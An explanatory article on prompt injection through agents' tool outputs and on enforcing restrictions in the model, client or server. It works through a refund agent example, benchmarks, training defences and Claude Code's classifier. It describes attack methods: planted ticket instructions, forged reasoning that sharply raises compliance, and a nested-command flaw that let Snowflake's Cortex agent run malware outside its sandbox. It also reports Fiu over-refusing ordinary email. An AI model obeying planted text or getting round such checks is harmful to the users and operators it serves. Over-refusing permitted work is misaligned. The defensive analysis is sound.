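# Prompt injection through tool outputs: enforcing an agent's restrictions in the prompt, the client or the server

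## How agents call tools, and where a restriction can be enforced

In a prompt injection attack, someone with no authority over a piece of software writes text that the software's language model reads and follows as an instruction. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that run in a loop, calling tools such as a mailbox search or a payment function and reading what those tools return. Anyone who can add text to a web page, email or support ticket that an agent reads may get the agent to do things its operator never wanted. Operators therefore set restrictions, such as a limit on payments or a ban on email to outside addresses. Security engineers disagree about which piece of software should refuse the forbidden actions.

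The software developer Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after Riley Goodside had shown that text submitted for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 drop the translation and print something else. In that early form, the attacker typed directly into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described an indirect form, in which the attacker instead leaves text where the model is likely to retrieve it. They found that Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser, followed instructions on that page even when the user could not see them. For an agent, every tool output is retrieved text of this kind.

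### The loop and the protocol

Suppose a retailer's customer support agent has three tools: one reads support tickets, one looks up orders, and one issues refunds. The retailer's rule for refunds is "at most $500, and only on this customer's orders", where "this customer" means whoever wrote the ticket.

A support employee asks the agent to deal with a ticket. The client, which is the application that runs the loop, assembles a text for the model. The text starts with the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which may well include the retailer's refund rule), followed by a description of each tool and then the employee's request. The model produces a tool call, a short structured block containing the name of the ticket-reading tool and the ticket's number. This block is only text, and it has no effect until the client extracts it and sends it to the tool server, the service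 that holds the tickets. The server returns the ticket, and the client adds it to the existing text and runs the model again on all of it. The model then calls for an order lookup and perhaps a refund. The client repeats the process for each call until the model replies without one.

The model can affect the retailer's money only through calls that other software carries out, and any of that software could block a call. But the model reads the ticket in the same text as the retailer's instructions, so a stranger has written part of what it reads before it produces the next call.

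Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. By its July 2026 release, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The official guide (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes an application that contains one client for each server it connects to, and servers that offer tools. A client sends a "tools/list" request and gets back each tool's name, plain-language description and argument schema. To use a tool, the client sends "tools/call" with the tool's name and arguments, and the application passes the result to the model as part of the conversation.

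The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides responsibility for security among several parties. Its architecture description makes the application responsible for enforcing security policies and obtaining consent. Under its tools specification, servers "must" validate inputs and implement access controls, while clients "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user a call's arguments before sending it. In a technical standard, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but neither ensures that a product implements the check. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) pointed out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that the protocol specifies how the parties communicate but does not itself enforce authentication or access control. The 2026 version moves critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators, according to SecurityWeek's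 *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*.

That version makes MCP stateless, which directly affects the refund rule. A server can no longer rely on state from earlier requests on a connection, so when it receives "refund order 5512", it must work out from the request itself on whose behalf the call is made. If the model fills in the customer's identity as an argument, text in a ticket can influence that argument as easily as it can influence the amount. The specification advises servers to treat identifiers that link one call to the next, such as a shopping basket number, as names that confer no rights, and to check the caller's authorisation every time. Servers should treat order numbers the same way.

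### Why planted text can work as an instruction

Now suppose that one ticket contains, below a complaint about a late parcel, a request for the agent to refund more than $500 on somebody else's order, which the rule forbids. Errico and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a customer uses a ticket to ask a support agent to gather internal logs and upload them to an outside address, supposedly for debugging. They add that such an agent cannot reliably tell operational information from malicious instructions.

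Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a careless program builds a command by pasting in a visitor's input, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and have it executed. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's input separately, and the database engine treats that input as a value, never as a command. In his 2022 post, Willison hoped for a similar interface to language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader told him that one GPT-3 variant already had two such slots and that text in the data slot could still override the instructions. Four days after the first post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but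 had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that the two-slot solution looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

The fullest explanation comes from David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who rejected the comparison with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A database engine processes commands and values separately, and a parameterised query enforces that separation. A language model processes everything together, predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a sequence that includes both the retailer's system prompt and the stranger's ticket. Developers can put markers around the ticket, train the model to prioritise the system prompt, or scan tool outputs for suspicious wording.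 In David C's view, all of these try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

This argument is about how models work and does not estimate how often attacks succeed. A model with no boundary between instructions and data might follow planted text once in ten attempts or once in a million, so training could still bring large improvements. The argument does imply that training cannot give the assurance of a parameterised query, where the engineer knows in advance that the attack will fail.

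David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and the problem arose only when someone later gave the compiler that permission. From then on the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the company and the user, and could not specify which one it was using for each file.

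A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. The refund agent can be one, because its power to pay comes from the retailer but its instructions may come from the ticket. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it. This works because the compiler's programmers can make it use the right capability at each step. Programmers can't control a language model that way, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable" and advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model produces. He adds that if a business cannot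 tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. To judge the possible damage, he says to assume the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, which for the retailer include the refund tool, and ask what the worst outcome would be.

### Where a restriction can act

Four pieces of software between the model's output and the transfer of money could each stop a refund. There is also a family of rules based on the history of the data as well as the call.

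| Place | What a check there can see | Who or what can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The system prompt, the request and all tool outputs so far | Any text the model reads can shift its behaviour |
| Client | The whole conversation and each proposed call | The user, and an agent that can reach the client's files or settings |
| Gateway (a separate service through which calls must pass) | Each call's tool name and arguments, and the results on their way back | Whoever administers the gateway |
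| Tool server | The call, the caller's credentials and the records behind the tool | Whoever runs the server |
| Data-flow rules | Labels that mark where each piece of data came from or who may see it | Whoever controls the software that keeps the labels |

The refund rule's first half, "at most $500", can be checked from the call's arguments alone, so a few lines of code could enforce it in the client, at the gateway or in the tool server. (If the retailer means $500 per customer and not per refund, the check also needs a record of earlier refunds.) The second half, "only on this customer's orders", also requires knowing who owns the order, which is recorded in the order database, and whose ticket the agent is working on, which must be established without relying on the model. MCP's July 2026 release made part of this easier for gateways. Requests over HTTP must now carry the tool's name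 in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse a tool without opening the body of the message. A server can also mark simple arguments, such as a whole-number amount, for copying into headers, but the order's owner is not in any header unless someone adds it.

Data-flow rules are the only entry in the table that is not a location. In one version, which David C credits to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent that has just read a stranger's ticket could then do only what that stranger may do. Software must track what the agent has read and block forbidden calls, and each function could sit in the client, at a gateway or in the tool server.

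Every check has a verdict (whether the call is allowed) and a refusal (blocking a call that isn't), and the two can happen on different machines. Arguments about where to enforce a restriction often blur them. When a client shows the employee a confirmation box, the employee gives the verdict and the client carries out the refusal. When a client consults a classifier, a model that judges whether an action looks harmful, the classifier may run in a vendor's data centre, but the refusal still depends on the program on the employee's laptop. If that program is replaced, the vendor's verdict still arrives, but nothing acts on it. Conversely, a gateway that nobody can bypass may take its verdicts from a classifier that makes mistakes, and it will then let some bad calls through and block some good ones.

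Enforcement is client-side when the user or the agent can change or replace the software that refuses a call, and server-side when the refusal happens on a machine that neither the agent nor its client can alter. These names are slightly misleading with MCP, where a "server" is any program that offers tools, even one running on the user's own machine, as many do. A spending limit inside such a local server is client-side by this definition, at least if the agent can edit files there.

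Web developers learned a similar lesson long before agents existed. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers servers that rely on their clients for protection. In its example, a client checks the user's password before sending a command to change an address. The server carries out any such command without verifying that the check took place, so an attacker can modify the client to skip it. MITRE advises repeating all of the client's security checks on the server. Client checks are still useful. They give users quick feedback, and if a server receives a request that an unmodified client would have blocked, that is a sign of an attack.

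On the web, the attacker controls the client. An attacker who writes a malicious ticket can only supply text and doesn't control the retailer's client, so a client that the agent can't alter enforces restrictions more reliably than a web page in a hostile browser. The two cases become more alike as the agent gains more control over the machine it runs on, and more alike still where employees can switch a rule off.

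The reference monitor has been computer security's standard for this kind of check since the 1970s. NIST, the US standards agency, lists it among its security controls, and CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces the wording: a monitor must be "tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to be subject to analysis and testing". A model's own judgement is arguably always invoked, since it comes before every call the model makes. But it isn't tamperproof, because the text the model reads can change its behaviour, and nobody can analyse it completely. A line of code in the refund server that compares an amount with 500 is easy to verify and hard for a ticket to tamper with. Whether it is always invoked depends on the retailer's other systems, such as whether there is a second route to the payment provider. A monitor can have all three properties and still enforce a poor rule. If the planted text asks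 for $300 back on the ticket writer's own order, even a flawless monitor will allow the refund because the rule permits it.

The loop continues after a refusal. Under the MCP tools specification, a server reports a failed call as an error with an explanation, and clients should pass such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This helps when the employee mistyped an order number, but an agent influenced by planted text also receives the reason for the refusal and may produce another call.

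### How tests score a defence

Researchers who test defences usually report attack success rate and utility. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Both are needed because an agent that refuses every call has an attack success rate of zero but can't complete any task that requires a tool.

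Much of the field takes both numbers from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has invented data, tools, user tasks ("pay this bill") and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals ("send money to this account"). The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting and places the attacker's text in a tool output that the agent will encounter during the user task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs: 40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking.

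After each run, ordinary code inspects the state of the simulated world to check, for example, whether the bill was paid and whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a second language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report utility both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, a run counts only if the agent completed the user's task and caused none of the attacker's side effects. *SecOPD* (2026) measures utility under attack only by whether the user's task was completed, so one run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker. This would happen if an agent issued the refund a customer was owed and then issued a second one to a stranger.

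AgentDojo is still in use. *Heads of Security* (2026) runs it alongside a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. But AgentDojo scores require some care to interpret.

The version that *SecOPD* uses has 949 pairs. All the added pairs are in the workspace, which grew from 240 pairs to 560, or from 38% of the total to 59%. A rate averaged over all pairs in 2024 therefore covers a different mix of cases from one in 2026.

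The attack count is strict and includes only attacks that complete the whole harmful task. One travel task asks the agent both to book an expensive hotel and to email out the user's personal details. In the original tests, agents often did one of the two, but the recorded success rate was 0%. For this reason, *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a relaxed count that also includes attempts at the harmful action with wrong or incomplete arguments. In some of the paper's trials, the attack success rate was zero, but the agent had often put off payments whose details were vague. The zero rate therefore partly reflects hesitation, which at a retailer would mean that some refunds are never paid.

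Utility under attack can come out too low for a reason unrelated to the defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) documents cases in which the attacker's text replaces the content the user needs, such as the details of the bill to be paid, so no agent could finish the task.

A more serious complaint is that many papers run the fixed attack text that comes with AgentDojo, although it was designed for others to keep adding attacks, including adaptive ones that target the particular defence under test. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the result a "false sense of security", because a defence can lower the attack success rate against a static template by refusing coarsely, and the test will not show that the defence cannot handle tasks where the right action depends on what a tool returned.

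The refund agent works under that condition, because it cannot determine what to refund until it has read the ticket. It is also a hard case for the simplest restriction that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, in which the model selects the tools it needs before reading any untrusted data and the rest are withheld. This stops attacks that need a tool the user's task does not. But in 17% of AgentDojo's original cases, the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack, and the same is true of a support agent that must be able to pay refunds. Any restriction on that agent has to check the amount, the order and the customer as well as the tool's name.

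## The case for the model: written rules and training

A check that enforced the refund rule perfectly would still allow the $300 refund on the ticket writer's own order, even though planted text had prompted it. If that customer's parcel had arrived on time, an employee who compared the complaint with the delivery record would refuse the refund. A capable model could refuse it for the same reason, because it reads the ticket, the record and the retailer's instructions together.

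Developers who want to put restrictions in the model start from cases like this. Whoever writes a policy must foresee a bad action and describe it in terms that code can check, such as a tool name or an amount. A model can work from a plain statement of what the operator wants and apply it to tickets that nobody foresaw. It can also allow an unusual but legitimate request that a cruder rule would block. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it was aiming for models that can handle "high-value tasks without significant prompt injection risk", and conceded that the problem was far from solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes training meant to make the model resist malicious instructions and still complete legitimate tasks. If such training works, the model stays just as useful to operators, and every application built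 on it gets the protection without extra code.

### Rules and markers in the prompt

The easiest method is to write the restriction into the system prompt. The retailer would state its refund rule and tell the agent to treat tickets as descriptions of customers' problems, never as instructions. This takes minutes and needs no new software, and the rule can be as subtle as English allows. But the model can only apply the rule about tickets if it can distinguish the ticket from other text.

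Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tried to make that easier in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Spotlighting means changing untrusted text so that its origin is obvious to the model, and explaining the change in the system prompt. They tested three versions. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the ticket. Datamarking inserts a special character between all the words, so a sentence in the middle of a long ticket is marked as clearly as the first one. Encoding converts the ticket into a code such as Base64, which a strong model can read but which doesn't look like a sentence addressed to it. On the GPT models of the time, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%, with little effect on task performance.

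The versions have different weaknesses. An attacker who learns the delimiter can imitate it, and a weaker model makes mistakes when it decodes the text. In all three, ordinary code marks every ticket, but nothing guarantees that the model will act on the marks.

### Training a model to rank its sources

A developer can also train the model to treat some sources as more authoritative than others. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. They used generated examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and to ignore or refuse those that conflict. For simplicity, they counted every instruction in a web page or other tool output as a conflict. The trained model resisted attacks better, including types absent from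 its training, but it also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

That simpler assumption doesn't suit the support agent. A ticket that reads "please refund my broken lamp" contains an instruction, and the employee who assigned the ticket wants the agent to consider it. A model that ignores every instruction in a ticket is useless to the retailer. The agent needs to judge which of the ticket's requests fall within the job the employee gave it, and a ranking of sources doesn't determine that.

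*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates instructions from data more strictly. A front end, written in ordinary code, puts the developer's prompt and the untrusted data in separate sections marked by reserved tokens. It deletes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an outsider can't forge a section boundary. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on examples with instructions planted in the data section, where the correct answer followed only the prompt. This comes close to the two-slot interface that Willison had hoped for in 2022. The front end guarantees that the boundary is in the right place, but there is no guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the data section, because it learned to do so from examples.

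A later method, SecAlign, trains the model to prefer an answer to a poisoned input that follows the prompt over one that follows the planted instruction. In *Meta SecAlign* (2025), Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues applied a version of this to Meta's Llama models, with a separate message role for untrusted data, and released the resulting models openly. They trained on general instruction-following data, yet the resistance to injection carried over to tool calling and web navigation. That transfer matters because the main attraction of a model-level defence is that it should work in situations its developers never saw.

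### Results from 2026

The large developers now train their models against automated attackers. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, and on 3.77% of its indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, which reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 18.

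Older tests no longer distinguish between the models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's safety report, reports a perfect score for GPT-5.6 Sol on known injections delivered through connectors, which link ChatGPT to outside services. GPT-5.5 Instant had already scored the same, and OpenAI dropped the test from the Astra report because it was saturated.

Anthropic's figures also support the case for the model. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on the company's system card. On a broader benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a comment Willison quoted on his blog.

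Models have improved greatly since the Bing Chat of 2023, but most of these measurements come from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach to both train and test Astra, so the 99.79% may partly reflect training against one attacker's methods. In its tests for jailbreaks (attempts by users to get harmful help), OpenAI guarded against this by taking half of the fixed prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, and Astra still did well. OpenAI doesn't mention such a split in its description of the internal injection test.

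Results also vary widely with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found no successful attacks in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The model therefore has no single attack success rate, and the retailer would need a rate measured on its own agent and tickets.

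### Six thousand emails against fifteen lines

Opus 4.6 was also the model in the best-known public test of written rules. In February 2026 the software developer Fernando Irarrázaval set up an assistant called Fiu on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. He gave it an email address and a file of secrets, and invited readers of the forum Hacker News to make it reveal the file for a cash prize. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a defence of about 15 lines in the system prompt. They put the file off limits and told the agent never to disclose credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data out when asked to by email.

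In three days, 1,600 senders wrote 4,000 emails. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and nobody had obtained the secret. The crude attempts failed at once. Irarrázaval judged that fake support tickets and messages from people posing as someone in authority came closer, but these failed too.

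It was a fairly clean test of the model because there were few other safeguards. The organiser, posting on the forum as cuchoi (2026), explained that Fiu was able to send email. Only the written instruction barred it from doing so without his approval. If the model had followed one planted request to reply with the file, no other software would have stopped it.

All 6,000 emails failed. If each had the same independent chance of success, that result would put the chance below about 1 in 2,000 with 95% confidence, because an attack that works once in 2,000 tries has only a 5% chance of failing 6,000 times in a row. But the emails weren't independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and an idea that fails once will tend to fail again. Counting people instead of emails gives a weaker bound of about 1 in 670. Both bounds apply only to the volunteers who took part, not to a skilled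 attacker with time and money.

The set-up also favoured the defence. One forum commenter predicted that the agent would win because it would read many attacks each time it checked its mailbox, and the clumsy ones would make the subtle ones stand out. According to the challenge's rules (cucho, 2026), Fiu did not know it was the target. Yet Irarrázaval found that around the 500th email the agent wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. A retailer's agent would have no such warning, because it would meet one malicious ticket among hundreds of ordinary ones. Entrants also got almost no feedback, because replies cost too much, and the rules limited or banned automated mass sending. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who could exchange 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. He also credits the strength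 of Opus 4.6 for the result and expects weaker models to do worse.

The challenge also didn't measure usefulness. Fiu's job was to read and summarise email, which never required the secret, so a flat ban on revealing it didn't get in the way, but the refund agent can't have a flat ban on refunds. Even so, Fiu's suspicion affected its ordinary work. After a few hundred attacks it began skipping emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. When somebody sent congratulations on the project's popularity, Fiu thanked them and warned that the compliment might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information.

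Willison took the result as a sign that the developers' training is working, which matched his own experience. He still wouldn't deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attempt might succeed where thousands have failed.

### How a model judges who is speaking

A written rule can fail because it reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the attack. Tags mark each part's role, such as user message or tool output, and a filter like StruQ's can stop outsiders from forging them. But the tags are tokens too, and no software outside the model ranks the authority of the retailer's rule against that of the ticket. The model ranks them only through a tendency it acquired in training. If models have no built-in boundary, as David C argues, they must identify who is speaking in some other way, and a study from March 2026 measured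 how they do it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models infer who wrote a piece of text mainly from how it sounds. To test this, they imitated the style of a model's private reasoning, which models learn to trust and act on, and placed the imitation in user messages or tool outputs. If the model relied on the tags that mark where text comes from, it would treat the imitation as someone else's writing and examine its claims. They ran the attack on six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5.

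The first test used 313 harmful chat requests from a standard benchmark. The models complied with 0–4% of them without the forged reasoning. When it was added, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the GPT-5 models 17–52% of the time. In the second test, which is closer to the retailer's problem, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to upload the file. The command alone worked 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning to the page raised the rate to 56–70% on every model.

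Two variations of the attack show that the forgeries worked because they sounded like the target model's own thinking, and that their arguments hardly mattered. In the first, a second language model reworded each forgery to keep the argument but remove the target model's characteristic phrasing. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, though this comparison seems to come from the chat requests and not from the web-page test. In the second, the researchers kept the style but replaced the justification with an absurd one. The attack still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications.

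The researchers then examined the internal activations of four open-weight models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the activations. Because the passages were the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the probe to real conversations in which they had relabelled the user's messages as tool output. If tags determined how the models represented roles, the probe should have identified these messages as tool output nearly every time. Instead, it gave them a 76–88% probability of being the user's and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's.

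This measure also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts with the same planted command, varying only the text that framed it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the model's activations looked least like those for a user's message, and 70% of the time when they looked most like them. So a ticket that reads like a message from the support employee may gain some of the employee's authority, even if every tag around it is correct.

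The researchers also found that the further a token was from the start of the text, the less the model represented it as system text, and adding system tags made no difference. They offer this as an explanation for an earlier observation that system prompts lose priority as they grow. An operator who responds to each new attack by adding more rules to the system prompt may be adding text that the model treats less and less as the operator's.

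*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 paper that Willison summarised, also provides evidence that models give their own reasoning special weight. The paper found that commercial models were much more likely to follow instructions that had got into their stored reasoning. The attack required control over the requests sent to the model, which the writer of a ticket doesn't have, and it stopped working after the researchers reported it to the providers.

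Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection largely by memorising what attacks look like. This would explain why the same models could ignore a familiar planted command but follow it when it came with forged reasoning. It also casts doubt on the claim that training doesn't make models less useful. A model that can't tell a user's request to upload a file from a stranger's has to treat both as possible attacks, so the upload depends on the model's guess about what is acceptable rather than on the user's authority.

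The conclusion may be too strong for the newest models. The study tested its attacks on models that came before Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and its probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Wallace and colleagues found in 2024 that resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks, which is hard to explain by memorisation alone. Developers have also had months to train against forged reasoning, though this could teach a model to recognise this one forgery without improving its ability to identify who is speaking. A role probe could help determine whether that ability had improved, but it needs access to a model's internal activations, which only the developers can readily provide for Opus 5 and Astra.

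## The case for the client: approvals, command lists, classifiers and sandboxes

If planted text causes the model to produce a tool call, the client can still refuse to send it. The client can also check the call against more of the conversation than a gateway or tool server normally has. The retailer's refund server, for example, receives one request and has no record of what the support employee typed.

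Some actions never reach a server. Suppose one of the retailer's developers asks a coding agent to fix a bug on the refund page. The agent edits source files, runs tests and installs packages on the developer's laptop. If text planted in a package's documentation leads the agent to issue a command that would delete a folder, only the client or the laptop's operating system can stop it.

Whether an action should be allowed can also depend on what the user has said. If a developer tells Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "don't push", meaning that it shouldn't upload its changes, the client's classifier blocks uploads that its default rules would allow. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any boundary that has to hold, because the client condenses long conversations and may drop the message that set the boundary.

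Claude Code combines approval prompts, command lists, a classifier and a sandbox, and Anthropic has published more about how well they work than most vendors have about theirs.

### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

The simplest check is to ask the user. In Manual mode, as described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code reads files freely but asks the user to approve or decline most file edits, shell commands and network requests before it makes them. This leaves the decision to the person who knows what the task was, but that person may have to answer hundreds of prompts in a day and may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

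Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to say no, although a plan gives them more to disagree with.

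Anthropic also ran a controlled study, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

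The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve every command would therefore have added little protection, since 110 would still have got through, compared with 116 for the classifier alone.

The drop within sessions is good evidence of fatigue, but the 13.6% may not hold in ordinary work. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which may have made them more careful. The 89% applies to plainly dangerous commands, but an attacker would try to make a command look routine. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

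In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. He also noted that the classifier had let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Command lists

A user who is tired of approval prompts can write rules in advance. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets a matching action run, an ask rule forces a prompt and a deny rule blocks the action. The client applies these rules with ordinary code, so the same command always gets the same decision. Lists work well for a narrow, repetitive job, such as having an agent run the retailer's test suite every night. The retailer can list the test command and have the client refuse anything else that would need approval.

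Command lists work less well when the agent needs general use of a shell, the program that runs typed commands, because many different commands can have the same effect. Anthropic warns administrators that a rule against a particular download program matches the command as the model writes it and can miss the same program invoked in another way. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for network limits that shouldn't depend on how a command is written.

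Cortex Code, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, had a more serious flaw of this kind when it came out in February 2026. Its client split each command into parts and asked the user to approve any part that wasn't on a list of safe commands. *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, a March report from the security firm PromptArmor, explains that the client failed to check parts nested in one particular way. Text planted in a code repository could therefore lead the agent to run an attacker's program without the user's approval. The agent could also ask to run a command outside the sandbox. The user was supposed to approve such requests, but because of the same flaw, the client didn't ask. The attack worked about half the time in PromptArmor's tests. Snowflake fixed the flaw in version 1.0.25 on 28 February.

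In one run, the work passed from the main agent to a subagent and then to a second subagent. The main agent told the user that it had found a malicious command and advised against running it, but the second subagent had already run it.

The list matched the command's form but did not account for its effect. In *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had seen similar lists in many agent tools and found them "inherently unreliable". He prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and to limit the process.

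### Auto mode: a classifier in place of the user

A classifier can consider what a command would do, which a list can't. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to let a classifier take over most of the user's approvals. In August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and current versions of Claude Code start in it on every plan. When the model proposes an action, the client works through a fixed order, which Anthropic documents:

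1. The client applies the allow, ask and deny rules. A deny rule blocks the action before the classifier has any part in it.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, apart from a set of protected files.
3. It submits nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the client gives the model the reason, and the model can look for another way to do the task.

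Each step has exceptions. The main one is that the client sets aside any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the client gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but removes tool outputs and the agent's own prose. Planted text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and a fooled agent's arguments can't influence its decision. The forged reasoning that misled agents in the role-confusion study would not reach it either. But the classifier also can't check where a detail came from. If the support agent proposed a $300 refund, the classifier would have the employee's request and the refund call but not the ticket, so it couldn't tell whether the complaint justified the payment.

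Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. A classifier that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. These results support the case for the client, because the user's messages were worth including and a gateway or tool server doesn't normally have them.

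The classifier runs in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

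Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes how the classifier ranks its rules. A "soft deny", such as the one against overwriting shared code history, doesn't apply if the user has asked for that exact action or if an administrator or developer has written an exception. A "hard deny" applies even then. Anthropic puts exfiltration in this category, so a user who wants to send company code to an outside service must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier has to interpret both kinds of rule, which are written in English, so even a hard deny has no effect if the classifier fails to recognise an upload as exfiltration. A deny rule at step 1 depends on the command's wording instead of the classifier's judgement.

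A separate probe on Anthropic's servers scans tool outputs for attempts to redirect the agent before they reach the model. If it finds one, it adds a warning. The agent still receives the text, so this defense relies on the model to heed the warning.

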